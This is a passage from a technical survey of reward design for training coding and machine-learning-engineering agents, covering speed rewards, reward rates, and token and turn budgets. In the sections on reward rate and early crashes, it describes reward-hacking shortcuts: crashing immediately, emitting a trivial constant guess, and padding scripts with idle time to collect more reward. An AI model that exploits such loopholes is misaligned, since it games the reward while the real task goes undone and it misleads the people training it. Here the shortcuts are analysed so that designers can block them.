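A reward can be too strict or too loose for any version of GRPO to learn from. Chambon and colleagues looked for such rewards with the offline simulator described earlier, which uses human solutions in place of the model's programs. The simulator imitates a steadily improving model by moving step by step from the slowest solutions to the fastest, and it plots the share that meets the speed requirement at each step.

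A good curve rises gradually. The most useful diagnostic was the average distance between the curve and a straight diagonal line from 0 to 1. Take five equally spaced quality levels, for which the diagonal is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1:

| Speed requirement | Share passing at each quality level | Average distance from diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose | 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| Too strict | 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.32 |
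| Gradual | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.04 |

All solutions in the upper half of the range pass the loose requirement, so a model that already writes good programs earns no extra reward for improving. A weak model never passes the strict requirement, so it gets no training signal.

The researchers then compared the diagnostics with the results of about 20 real training runs of the 7B model. The table gives rank correlations between each diagnostic and the share of programs that met each standard after training.

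| Diagnostic | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the diagonal | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| How consistently passing rises with quality | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Steepness of the rise | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average share passing | 0.19 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| Noise around the curve | −0.34 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The first three diagnostics predicted speed well. None predicted correctness, which is unsurprising because the simulator ranks solutions by speed. For the same reason, it helps little in deciding how to combine speed with correctness. It also models how a reward changes as programs improve, but not how a policy changes in response to the reward. Chambon and colleagues recommend it for rejecting bad settings but doubt that it can rank the good ones. For example, when rewards were based on rank among human solutions,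 its results suggested that a pass mark at the fastest 10% was too strict and one at the fastest 90% was too loose.

### The added training time

Timing programs on large inputs makes training slower. In Chambon and colleagues' runs, adding the new tests to correctness-only training increased wall-clock training time by about 25% on average. Then switching to the speed reward changed it by at most another 5%, since ranking a program against stored times takes very little computation.

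The rest of the difference comes mostly from wasted attempts. On the 7B model, the trainer skipped 25% of batches because they had zero advantage under ordinary correctness-only training, 28% with the new tests and 32% with the speed reward. On CWM 32B, the skipped share fell by a tenth. That model often solves a task in every attempt, and a speed reward lets the trainer learn from some of those groups of attempts, which it would otherwise skip.

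To check whether the speed reward was worth the extra time, the researchers stopped the 7B speed run after 7,000 updates and compared it with 10,000 updates of ordinary correctness-only training. With overheads of 25% and 5%, the speed run could have completed about 7,600 updates in the same time. The two runs were equally correct, but 17.6% of the speed run's programs were both correct and in the fastest 30%, compared with 7.7% for the correctness-only run. The overhead figures measure elapsed time, so they leave out the separate processors that time the programs and the work of building the tests.

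### A frontier between wrong answers and slow programs

Stricter demands on efficiency can also change how a model fails. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model with pass-or-fail rewards that differed only in which tests they used. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs of up to about 100 characters, while the strictest used every test, including large ones that a brute-force program cannot finish in time. The researchers then evaluated all the copies on the full tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems.

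On hard problems, a 32B model trained only on tests with inputs of up to 1,000 characters exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts and gave a wrong answer or crashed in 37.5%. When the model was trained on all the tests, time and memory failures fell to 8.7%, while wrong answers and crashes rose to 49.0%. These figures are averages over three training runs for each version. Across the whole benchmark, the two versions solved almost the same share of problems, 61.7% and 61.6%, so a trainer who logs only the pass rate would miss the trade-off. Zheng and colleagues call it a correctness–efficiency frontier, and they found it in models that only reason, models that can run Python and agents that work in a terminal.

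A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug that the time limit hides. To check, the researchers reran such programs with a time limit 100 times as long, and had a language model judge most of those that still did not finish. Between 5% and 32% of the programs were wrong, depending on the training condition, but the exchange remained.

One problem is to work out where a set of bars comes to rest after falling down a grid. The model trained on small inputs simulated the fall step by step and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on every test gave wrong answers in all five. In the attempt that the paper prints, it began with a segment tree, a faster but more complicated data structure. Pressure for efficiency can lead a model to try algorithms that it cannot yet write correctly.

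The same study found a way to move along the frontier without further training. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and the researchers combined the weights of the loosely and strictly trained models:

new weights = loose weights + α × (strict weights − loose weights)

If a weight is 0.20 in the loose model and 0.26 in the strict one, α = 0.5 gives 0.23, which is interpolation, and α = 1.5 gives 0.29, which is extrapolation. Values of α between 0 and 1 produced models along the frontier between the two originals. Values above 1 extended the frontier, producing models that exceeded limits less often but gave more wrong answers than the trained models. In the 32B model that could run Python, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, it fell, mainly because the model ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer.

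Extrapolation also made correct programs somewhat faster. On 141 problems that both models solved, the model at α = 2 had an average speedup of 1.14 over the strict one. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the average speedup was 1.30. One strict 32B run of the reasoning-only model took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, so an adjustment after training that needs little compute is attractive. However, it requires a second, loosely trained model and may increase wrong answers.

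### Whether speed must cost correctness

The frontier seems to conflict with the results on DMC-Optim, where Chambon and colleagues made programs much faster with little or no loss of correctness on two of their three models. The difficulty of the problems explains part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues found the trade-off only on problems near the limit of a model's ability, which were the hard ones for the 32B model but included medium ones for a 7B model. With the speed reward, the success rate of Chambon and colleagues' CWM 32B rose slightly on the hard DMC-Optim problems, from 49.5% to 50.6%, but fell from 29.8% to 25.8% on the hard LiveCodeBench problems, which are more difficult.

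The speed reward caused only part of that fall. Correctness-only training on the new tests had already lowered the figure to 26.9%. The results for all LiveCodeBench problems follow a similar pattern (percentage correct):

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 44.2 | 52.7 | 56.4 |
| Correctness only, new tests | 42.1 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
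| Pass mark at the fastest 30% | 40.6 | 49.1 | 53.9 |
| Gate with several levels of speed credit | 41.6 | 52.4 | 53.8 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty of about 4 points from the choice of test problems, but every figure is lower than the one for the original tests.

The scores also depend on whether slow programs count as correct. Chambon and colleagues removed the time limits for these figures, so even a very slow program could pass. In Zheng and colleagues' reclassification test, about a third of the reasoning-only model's over-limit programs passed when given 100 times as long. If the same share applied to the failure rates above, removing the limits would add about 5.4 points to the loosely trained model's score on hard problems and 3.0 points to the strictly trained model's, making the strictly trained model look about 2.4 points worse by comparison.

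How much correctness a model loses may depend on the reward. Zheng and colleagues gave partial credit for passing the smaller tests, and the resulting models stayed on the same frontier. Under that reward, a program that is too slow for large inputs scores the same as one that gives wrong answers on them. A correctness gate separates the two cases, which may be why it preserved correctness on Qwen 2.5 32B better than the pass mark did. No study has tested this explanation directly.

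Some of the loss may also be temporary. After 1,000 updates, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 46.1% of DMC-Optim problems when trained with the pass mark and 49.2% when trained on correctness alone. After 10,000 updates, it solved 55.7% and 54.8%, respectively. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, CWM 32B trained with a pass mark at the fastest 50% was less accurate than the correctness-only version on a single attempt, but both solved 44.7% when given ten attempts. The speed reward seems to have made correct solutions less frequent without removing the model's ability to find them.

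Telling the model why it failed may help too. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed a 32B model its failed programs, with a summary of which tests had timed out or given wrong answers, and trained it on new attempts. Timeouts and wrong answers both became less common, and the model solved 62.6% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 61.2% for a version that got the same number of extra attempts without the feedback. The gains were smaller and less consistent in the other settings they tried.

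## Programs that take minutes or hours to run

Most of the speed tests described so far take a fraction of a second. Machine-learning engineering agents write slower programs, which load a dataset, train a model on it and predict answers for examples held back for testing. Researchers often train and test these agents on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past contests from the competition site Kaggle. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run on a standard problem averages nearly 200 seconds. At that speed, running a batch of 128 scripts for one update to the policy takes about seven hours of machine time.

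A timing error of tens of milliseconds hardly matters for programs that run for minutes or hours, but these programs create two other difficulties. Far fewer attempts fit into training, and the reward is a score, such as accuracy, that often rises with running time. A correctness gate can separate scripts that crash from scripts that work, but it cannot determine how much extra running time a gain in accuracy justifies.

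One solution is to shorten the runs. Zhou and colleagues found that the size of the dataset accounts for most of the running time. Shrinking the real datasets would have broken the fixed test sets and made the leaderboard scores meaningless, so the researchers had language models invent new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each. Runs then took under 15 seconds, which made GRPO practical. Across three models, the share of MLE-Bench tasks that earned a medal was 20 to 67% higher, in relative terms, than after supervised training alone.

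Small datasets reduce the compute needed for training, but they are a poor guide to how much compute a program will use on the full data. One of the original tasks had 196,157 training examples, about a thousand times as many as its replacement. As with short tests, two methods can look equally fast on 200 examples and differ enormously in speed on the full data. A trainer who wants to reward speed therefore still needs some long runs.

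### Drifting towards quick scripts

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 MLE-Bench tasks. The reward was the script's test score, with no penalty for time. Even so, on a task of predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, the average running time of the model's scripts fell sharply. Training settled on logistic regression, a simple linear method, which ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A slower script, which used many decision trees and searched for good settings, scored 0.66 in 115 seconds. Some users would happily accept a score 0.02 lower for a hundredfold speedup, but the reward was not designed to make that trade.

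Yang and colleagues blame asynchronous training, in which the learner updates the policy without waiting for every script to finish. Waiting wastes machine time. If eight machines run seven 1-minute scripts and one 20-minute script, they are busy for only 27 of the 160 machine-minutes before the next batch starts. But if the learner trains on whatever has finished, its data may include too few slow scripts.

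To correct for this, they estimate how many attempts of each kind the learner receives in a period T:

attempts = probability of the script × T / duration of the script

The policy's total push towards a script is the number of attempts multiplied by their average advantage. Dividing by duration would therefore give quick scripts more influence, so Yang and colleagues multiply each attempt's update by its duration to cancel the division:

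weighted update = duration × advantage × gradient of the attempt's log-probability

The gradient is the change to the model's weights that makes the attempt more likely. Suppose the model chooses a 1-minute script and a 20-minute script equally often, and each has an advantage of +0.1.

| | 1-minute script | 20-minute script |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in 60 minutes, by the formula | 30 | 1.5 |
| Total push without weighting | 3.0 | 0.15 |
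| Duration weight | 1 | 20 |
| Total push with weighting | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In practice, they also divide every weight by the average duration in the batch to avoid very large updates. The ratio between the weights stays at 20 to 1.

### Whether slow scripts really go missing

The correction is only as good as the formula for the number of attempts, which does not fit the simplest arrangement. Suppose one machine draws a script from the policy, runs it to the end and then draws another. With the same two scripts, an average attempt takes 10.5 minutes, so the machine completes about 5.7 attempts an hour, half of them quick and half slow. The correct formula for this machine is:

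attempts = probability of the script × T / average duration of all scripts

The policy sets how often the machine starts each script, so slow scripts reduce the total number of attempts but not their own share of it. Yang and colleagues' formula would be right if the policy instead gave each script half of the machine's time.

On such a machine, duration weighting creates a bias instead of removing one. The two scripts contribute equally before weighting, but the slow one contributes 20 times as much afterwards. This can favour worse scripts. If the expected score is 0.60, a 1-minute script that scores 0.80 gets a weighted advantage of 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, while a 20-minute script that scores 0.65 gets 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. A policy could also increase the weighted advantage of any above-average script by adding idle time to it. The weighting does not simply favour slowness, though, because it also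 discourages slow scripts that score below average 20 times as strongly.

The trainer loses slow scripts when it discards unfinished runs, as the published training procedure appears to do. For each update, it launches more scripts than it needs, waits until a set number have finished, and then starts again with a fresh set. Suppose it launches 32 quick and 32 slow scripts on 64 machines and keeps the first 40 to finish. It keeps all 32 quick scripts but only 8 slow ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. Weighting by duration, with 1 for quick scripts and 20 for slow ones, then overcorrects by a factor of five. The correct weight is 1 divided by the chance that the trainer keeps the script, which gives a weight of 1 for quick scripts and 4 for slow ones. If the trainer keeps only the first 32, it gets no slow scripts, and weighting cannot correct for that.

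The size of the bias therefore depends on how the system treats late runs. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), workers submit each run as it finishes, and the learner trains on the next completed batch. If the system keeps late runs, they enter later batches, and over time the mix of runs matches the policy's probabilities. The bias is then mostly confined to the start of training, when only short runs have had time to finish. Both *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe this start-up problem. The Solar team generated several batches' worth of runs before the first update, then filled each batch with runs across the range of lengths.

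A lasting bias is more likely when a system drops runs for being out of date. *K2-Horizon* (2026) drops any run that contains text from a policy more than five updates old, and long runs are the most likely to exceed that limit. Solar Open 2 keeps many of them by excluding only the outdated text from the update. *VenusRL* (2026) points out that an age limit can also protect slow runs if the system enforces it by pausing new work. Short runs then cannot overtake a long one indefinitely. These systems deal mainly with long conversations between a model and its tools, but the same effects apply to long-running scripts.

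### Other reasons for simple scripts

With duration weighting, the agent of Yang and colleagues found slower but better scripts, including some that used gradient boosting, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence. Running times still tended to fall during training. The comparison includes running times but no table of final scores with and without the weighting. The trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received no further training, by an average of 22%. That result also depends on two other changes to training and counts the best of 128 scripts, so it is weak evidence of the weighting's effect.

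The penalty for failure may explain part of the remaining drift. A script that failed earned −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it had reached, while working scripts usually earned between −1 and 1. If the logistic regression never crashes, it earns 0.64 on average. The slower script earns 0.66 when it works, but if it crashes more than about once in 500 runs, its average falls below 0.64. Complicated code written by a small model will probably crash far more often than that.

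*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar drift with no penalty for run time and a milder penalty for failure, since proposals that failed to run earned 0. Its researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose improvements to a program that trains a small language model. At the start, 51 of 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas, and by the end 119 did. The average reward rose, but the best reward in each batch did not. Proposals that followed longer reasoning failed to run more often, which the researchers think pushed the model towards simple ideas. Duration weighting would not remove this incentive, because it comes from the risk of failure.

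### Charging for time at the agent's own rate

A designer may also want quick scripts. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge for time on purpose. (This Yang also led the study of duration weighting.) Their goal is the reward rate, the reward that a policy earns per unit of time in the long run:

reward rate = average reward per attempt / average time per attempt

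To raise it, they train on an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r − rate × time

Here r is the script's score. The subtracted amount is what the agent could have earned elsewhere in the same time. The adjustment follows from the rule for differentiating a fraction. If R is the average reward and D the average time, then:

gradient of R/D = (gradient of R − rate × gradient of D) / D

An update that follows r − rate × time therefore moves the policy in the direction that raises R/D. Dividing by D changes only the size of the step, and Tian and Yang leave it out.

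Suppose one script scores 0.80 in 60 minutes and another scores 0.70 in 10. Which one training favours depends on the rate:

| Rate per minute | Slow script: 0.80 in 60 min | Quick script: 0.70 in 10 min | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Slow |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.69 | Slow |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Quick |
| 0.0133 | 0 | 0.57 | Quick |
| 0.07 | −3.40 | 0 | Quick |

The slow script scores 0.10 more than the quick one but takes 50 minutes longer, so the quick script becomes better once the penalty exceeds 0.002 per minute. A designer who sets the penalty by hand can choose a value on either side of that threshold, but Dinkelbach's method, which calculates the penalty from the scripts' scores and run times, ends above it here. The method starts with a penalty of 0, at which the slow script is better. That script earns 0.80 / 60, or 0.0133 per minute, which becomes the new penalty.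 The quick script is then better, and it earns 0.70 / 10, or 0.07 per minute. It is still better at a penalty of 0.07, so the calculation stops. The method finds the highest reward rate without trying every possible policy.

### Estimating the rate

The true rate of the best policy is unknown, and measuring even the current policy's rate with fresh runs would take a long time. Tian and Yang instead estimate the best policy's rate from runs already completed during training. The agent works on 128 chains of scripts in parallel, each script usually revising an earlier one, and the trainer adds up the reward and time in each chain. It then fits a joint probability distribution to the total reward and the logarithm of the total time, giving older evidence less weight at each step. It draws 1,000 simulated batches from this distribution and divides the total reward in each batch by the total time.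 The estimate is the 95th percentile of the results, a high percentile that moves it towards the rate a better policy could achieve.

Tian and Yang prove that in a simplified setting with exact estimates, the procedure reaches the best rate in a finite number of steps. For inexact estimates, they prove upper and lower limits, but the lower limit weakens as the gap between the shortest and longest running times grows. Their scripts take between 0.1 and 600 seconds, a ratio of 6,000. For that range, the lower limit is above zero only if every estimate is accurate to within about 0.02%, so the proof does little to rule out a rate that is too low.

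A reward rate also depends on which result scores zero. Adding 0.5 to every reward changes nothing in GRPO, but it raises the reward rate and therefore the penalty for each minute. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a script that writes the same guess for every example scores 0.5 almost instantly. At a reward rate of 0.07 per minute, its adjusted reward is still about 0.5, while the legitimate quick script gets 0. Tian and Yang used the raw score on 15 of their 22 tasks, so their agent may have been able to use this shortcut, although their reported average scores suggest that it did not become the agent's usual strategy. Subtracting the score of a trivial guess before adjusting for time would remove the shortcut.

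### Scripts that crash early

Penalising time creates another shortcut, which Tian and Yang did have to block. If a failed script scores 0, its adjusted reward is −rate × time, which is almost 0 for a script that crashes on its first line. Crashing therefore beats any genuine attempt whose score is smaller than its time penalty. At 0.07 per minute, the slow script in the example gets −3.40, while a script that crashes after one second gets −0.001. Such attempts are common, because a policy's adjusted rewards average exactly 0 when the penalty rate equals its average score divided by its average time. If the trainer sets a higher rate to reflect a better policy, the average genuine attempt does worse than an instant crash.

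They therefore charged every failure for the full time limit and subtracted a further 10:

adjusted reward of a failure = −10 − rate × time limit

With a limit of 10 minutes and a rate of 0.07, every failure gets a reward of −10.7, however soon it happens. The worst possible working script, which scores 0 and uses the whole 10 minutes, gets −0.7. The time charge alone would stop an early crash from getting a higher reward than a working script, and the fixed penalty adds a margin of 10. A penalty that large also makes ambitious scripts risky, for the same reason as before. A smaller one might discourage crashes nearly as well, but the study does not test this.

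### Results on two benchmarks

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on 22 MLE-Bench tasks with a penalty for running time, and compared it with a version trained on the score alone. They measured the average score across the chains within a fixed total running time. After they dropped the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements, penalising running time improved scores by 19.2% on average. On a task of identifying who wrote horror stories, the version trained on the score alone wrote a script with 1,200 boosted trees, which took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. The version trained with the time penalty used logistic regression, the simple method that looked like a failure on the pizza task. Its script took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

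The researchers stopped each script after 10 minutes, or 20 minutes on four tasks, but running a batch of 128 scripts, 16 at a time, could still take 80 minutes. The prompts asked both the baseline and the version trained to save time to keep running time low. Measuring scores within a fixed total time favours the version trained to save time, which is fair if the user has such a time limit. The 19.2% average combines percentage changes in different kinds of score, so it has no simple meaning for any one task.

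The second benchmark was the NanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model to a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The 4B model proposed changes in words, and a stronger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote the code. Within the same time budget, the version trained on the reward rate beat the target loss by a margin 85.7% larger than the baseline's. For example, if the baseline finished 0.007 below 3.28, the version trained on the reward rate would finish 0.013 below it.

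The baseline in this comparison also rewarded speed, since its reward depended on the time taken to reach the target. The result therefore compares two ways of penalising time and does not show the effect of adding a penalty. The two rewards also traded loss against seconds differently, which could affect how far below the target each version went. Each version had only two training runs of ten updates. Once a script had reached the target, the baseline applied a fixed penalty per second, with 20 seconds counting the same as 0.001 of loss. But its reward also differed from the reward-rate method's in other ways, such as how much it gave for reaching the target. Neither benchmark includes a version that differs from the reward-rate method only in using a fixed penalty per second, so the benefit of estimating the rate remains unknown.

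### When to cancel the pull and when to add one

A designer should remove the scheduling bias in either case, because it penalises running time at a rate that nobody chose and that changes with the number of machines. The safest way is to keep late runs and use them in a later update. If the system has to discard some runs, the trainer can weight the others by the inverse of their chance of being kept, as long as some slow runs remain. Weighting by duration makes sense only if the number of runs kept falls in inverse proportion to their duration. The designer can check this by logging how many scripts of each duration start and how many reach the learner.

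Whether to add a charge then depends on how often the script will run. Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour, or 5 cents a minute, and the user would pay $10 for another 0.01 of score. A minute of machine time is worth 0.00005 of score, so a script that runs once should take the full 60 minutes to reach 0.80. If the user retrains the model every day for a year, each extra minute is repeated 365 times and is worth about 0.018 of score, so the 10-minute script is better.

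A fixed penalty per unit of compute like this suits a single task better than a reward rate does. The reward rate adds up the rewards of all attempts, so ten scripts that each score 0.70 count as 7.0, but someone who needs one good model keeps only the best. The reward rate suits an agent with a steady stream of tasks, where every minute spent on one delays the next.

Neither kind of penalty helps if the user has already paid for the machine until a deadline, because unused minutes are worth nothing. *AgentTime* (2026) describes the opposite approach for this situation, a system called Timely Machine that rewards models for using their whole time budget.

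## Charging the agent for its own work

Script run time is only part of an agent's compute cost. On each turn, a coding agent sends its history to the model, which writes reasoning and a command. The agent runs the command and adds the result to the history. The cost therefore includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Bai and colleagues, who found that a coding task given to an agent uses about a thousand times as many tokens as a coding question in a chat. They also found that one run of a task can use thirty times as many tokens as another run of the same task.

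### Why long sessions cost so much

A language model keeps no memory between turns, so it has to read the whole history again each time. If the instructions take s tokens and each turn adds a tokens to the history, the model reads s + (k − 1) × a tokens on turn k. Over n turns, that adds up to:

tokens read = n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of turns. Companies that sell access to models partly offset this by charging less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses price weights of 1 for a token of new input, 0.1 for cached input and 4 for output. The table applies these weights to an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,500 tokens per turn, 300 of which the model writes. It assumes that text repeated from earlier turns is always billed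 as cached input.

| Turns | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost, in units of one new input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 117,500 | 40,400 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 385,000 | 92,650 |
| 40 | 12,000 | 1,370,000 | 242,150 |
| 80 | 24,000 | 5,140,000 | 721,150 |

Going from 40 to 80 turns multiplies the tokens read by 3.75 and the cost by about 3, even with the discount.

Li and colleagues measured real sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 69 turns and 4.5 million tokens per issue. Input made up 99.6% of those tokens, and 92% of the input was cached. With the same price weights, cached history makes up about half of the bill, new input about 41%, and the model's output about 9%.

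Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only solved issues, made sessions longer. Turns rose by 38% and tokens by 51%, to 6.8 million tokens. Tokens grew faster than the number of turns but slower than the square of the number of turns, probably in part because the model could read at most 131,072 tokens at once.

Token and tool-call counts can be poor proxies for this bill. When Li and colleagues pruned and summarised old history, token use fell from 4.5 to 3.2 million, but the estimated cost rose by 30% because changing the history made much of the cache useless. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, gave the agent Claude Code a search tool that uses a map of the program's structure. The agent made 27 to 31% fewer tool calls, but its cost rose by 8% on one benchmark (within the noise) and 12% on another. Each query to the new tool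 returned at least eight times as much text as the other searches, and work moved from a cheap helper model to the more expensive main one.

### Turning a limit into a price

A designer could subtract a fixed price per token from the reward, but it is hard to know in advance what price will produce acceptable spending. It is often easier to name a limit, B, and let training find the price. This is a constrained optimisation problem:

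maximise average success, subject to average cost ≤ B

The Lagrangian form replaces the limit with a price, λ, which cannot be negative:

L = average success − λ × (average cost − B)

For a given λ, λ × B is constant, so the trainer can drop it and use success minus λ × cost as an ordinary reward. After each batch, the trainer raises λ if the average cost was above the limit B and lowers it if the average was below.

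A limit on the average has a weakness. If half of the users allow 10 turns and half allow 30, an agent that always takes 20 meets the average limit but overspends for half of them. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, therefore limit how often the agent overspends, separately for each budget b:

maximise average success, subject to P(cost > b) ≤ δ for every b

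Here P means probability, and δ is the share of attempts that may exceed the budget, which they set to 5%. Each budget has its own price, and an attempt pays it only if it overspends:

reward = success − price, if the attempt exceeds its budget

new price = old price + step × (share of attempts over budget − δ)

Success is 1 or 0, and the penalty starts at 0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the step size was 0.24. Suppose half of the attempts with a 15-turn budget exceed it. The penalty becomes 0 + 0.24 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.108. If 30% exceed the budget in the next batch, the penalty rises to 0.108 + 0.24 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.168. A solved task then earns 1 within the budget and 0.832 over it, while a failure earns 0 within the budget and −0.168 over it. If no attempt exceeds the budget in a later batch, the penalty falls by 0.012, so it can rise much faster than it falls.

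Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty so that a solved task over budget never scores below a failure within budget. Training therefore can't guarantee that the 5% target is met, because an agent may keep exceeding the budget after the penalty has reached its maximum.

A fixed penalty for exceeding the compute budget has no effect when every attempt in a group exceeds it, because it lowers all their rewards equally. This can easily happen early in training, when budgets are tight and the agent wastes compute. Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the excess solves this, because an attempt 20% over budget then loses less reward than one 90% over.

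### Ten ways to score an overspend

Lamb and colleagues compared ten such rewards on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing Python code. The budget limited turns, calls to the apps or tokens the model wrote, and a separate policy was trained for each type of limit. The agent saw its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after every turn. The researchers also trained agents to move through BabyAI, a simple grid world, with a limit on turns.

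The table shows what each reward gives for attempts that use half or one and a half times the budget. The last column is the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of tasks the agent solved within budget and the best share that any of the ten rewards achieved at that budget. The two learned prices use the 0.168 from the example.

| Reward | Solved, half | Solved, 1.5 times | Failed, half | Failed, 1.5 times | Average gap |
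|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus size penalty | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.42 | 2.92 |
| Zero for any overspend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Straight-line charge from the first action | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Curved penalty beyond the budget | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Curved penalty from the start | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Success credit that decays beyond the budget | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 4.32 |
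| Fixed −1 for any overspend | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned price alone | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.17 | 7.46 |
| Attempt cut off at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.56 |
| Straight-line penalty beyond the budget | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

The simple rule of giving no reward to any attempt that exceeds its budget scored within half a point of the best method. Cutting attempts off at the limit gives the same rewards but scored more than four points lower. Lamb and colleagues explain that, without a cutoff, training still includes the actions an attempt takes after exceeding its budget, and the update discourages those actions if another attempt in the group succeeded within budget. Cutting attempts off removes those actions, though it also makes training faster.

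Agents trained with a fixed reward of −1 for going over budget generally stayed within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks. Suppose an agent will solve the task if it continues, but has a 60% chance of going over budget first. Continuing earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 on average, so the agent does better by giving up, which earns 0. If going over budget earns 0 instead of −1, continuing earns 0.4 on average. A penalty that grows linearly beyond the budget is too lenient, because a solved task that is 10% over budget still earns 0.95, although the evaluation counts it as a failure.

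The ranking near the top is uncertain because most of the results come from one training run each. When the researchers repeated the runs with the straight-line penalty two more times, the scores differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. Repeats with the curved penalty beyond the budget differed by a few points, still far more than the 0.41 points between the top two methods. The zero rule is therefore a sensible place to start, since it has no penalty weight to tune.

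Before training, the 9B model solved only 37% of tasks within a generous budget of 36 turns, and the 4B model solved 19%. Agents trained with the better rewards generally used more turns and tokens when they had larger budgets or harder tasks. When turns were scarce, they made more app calls per turn, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 turns compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per turn whatever the budget. The improvements carried over to budgets not seen in training and, for turn budgets, to harder tasks and a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

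The token budgets covered only what the model wrote, which was less than 1% of all tokens in the sessions that Li and colleagues measured. A limit on turns may therefore control total token use better, because the model rereads the whole history on every turn. No agent handled two kinds of budget at once, and none complied perfectly, so a user with a strict limit still has to enforce it.

### Charging only when the agent already succeeds

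Long coding sessions have no natural budget, since a hard bug may need far more work than an easy one. Li and colleagues instead compare the token use of attempts at the same issue, and let that comparison matter only when the agent solves the issue fairly often. They add an efficiency advantage to the ordinary one from GRPO, with this weight:

weight = 0.3 × (share solved − 0.6) / 0.4, or 0 if the share is below 0.6

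If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, the weight on the compute penalty is 0 and only success counts. The weight rises to about 0.11 with 12 successes and 0.3 with 16. The trainer then sets negative advantages to zero for successful attempts and positive advantages to zero for failed ones. When all 16 attempts succeed, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, but this method still reinforces the solutions that used less compute.

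The efficiency advantage has two parts. The first compares the number of tokens an attempt used with the median for attempts that had the same outcome. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so comparing all attempts with the same median would partly measure success again. The second part penalises the fifth of turns on which the model was most certain about its next tokens. The researchers had found that these turns more often repeat a tool call, produce a tool error or belong to a long stretch of only reading files. Penalising a random fifth of turns instead led the model to solve fewer issues (36.8% vs 40.0%) and use more tokens (5.4 million vs 4.5 million).

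They trained three Qwen3.5 models on 640 tasks. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved and the tokens used per issue, in millions.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | With the efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 32.8%, 4.5 | 37.4%, 6.8 | 40.0%, 4.5 |
| 9B | 45.0%, 4.5 | 47.0%, 5.9 | 49.2%, 3.5 |
| 35B | 57.2%, 2.9 | 59.2%, 5.2 | 60.6%, 2.7 |

Most of the saving is relative to ordinary GRPO. The 4B model solved more issues after training than before, but it used as many tokens and its estimated cost in money was about the same.

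When the researchers removed the rules that put success first and kept the efficiency advantage, the 4B model used only 2.1 million tokens but solved 29.2% of issues, fewer than before training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, found a similar effect in agents that answer questions by searching for documents. On one benchmark, accuracy was 37.5% when the weight on saving searches rose with the share of correct answers in the group. It was 35.4% with a constant full weight and 34.8% with no reward for saving searches.

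### Telling the agent its budget

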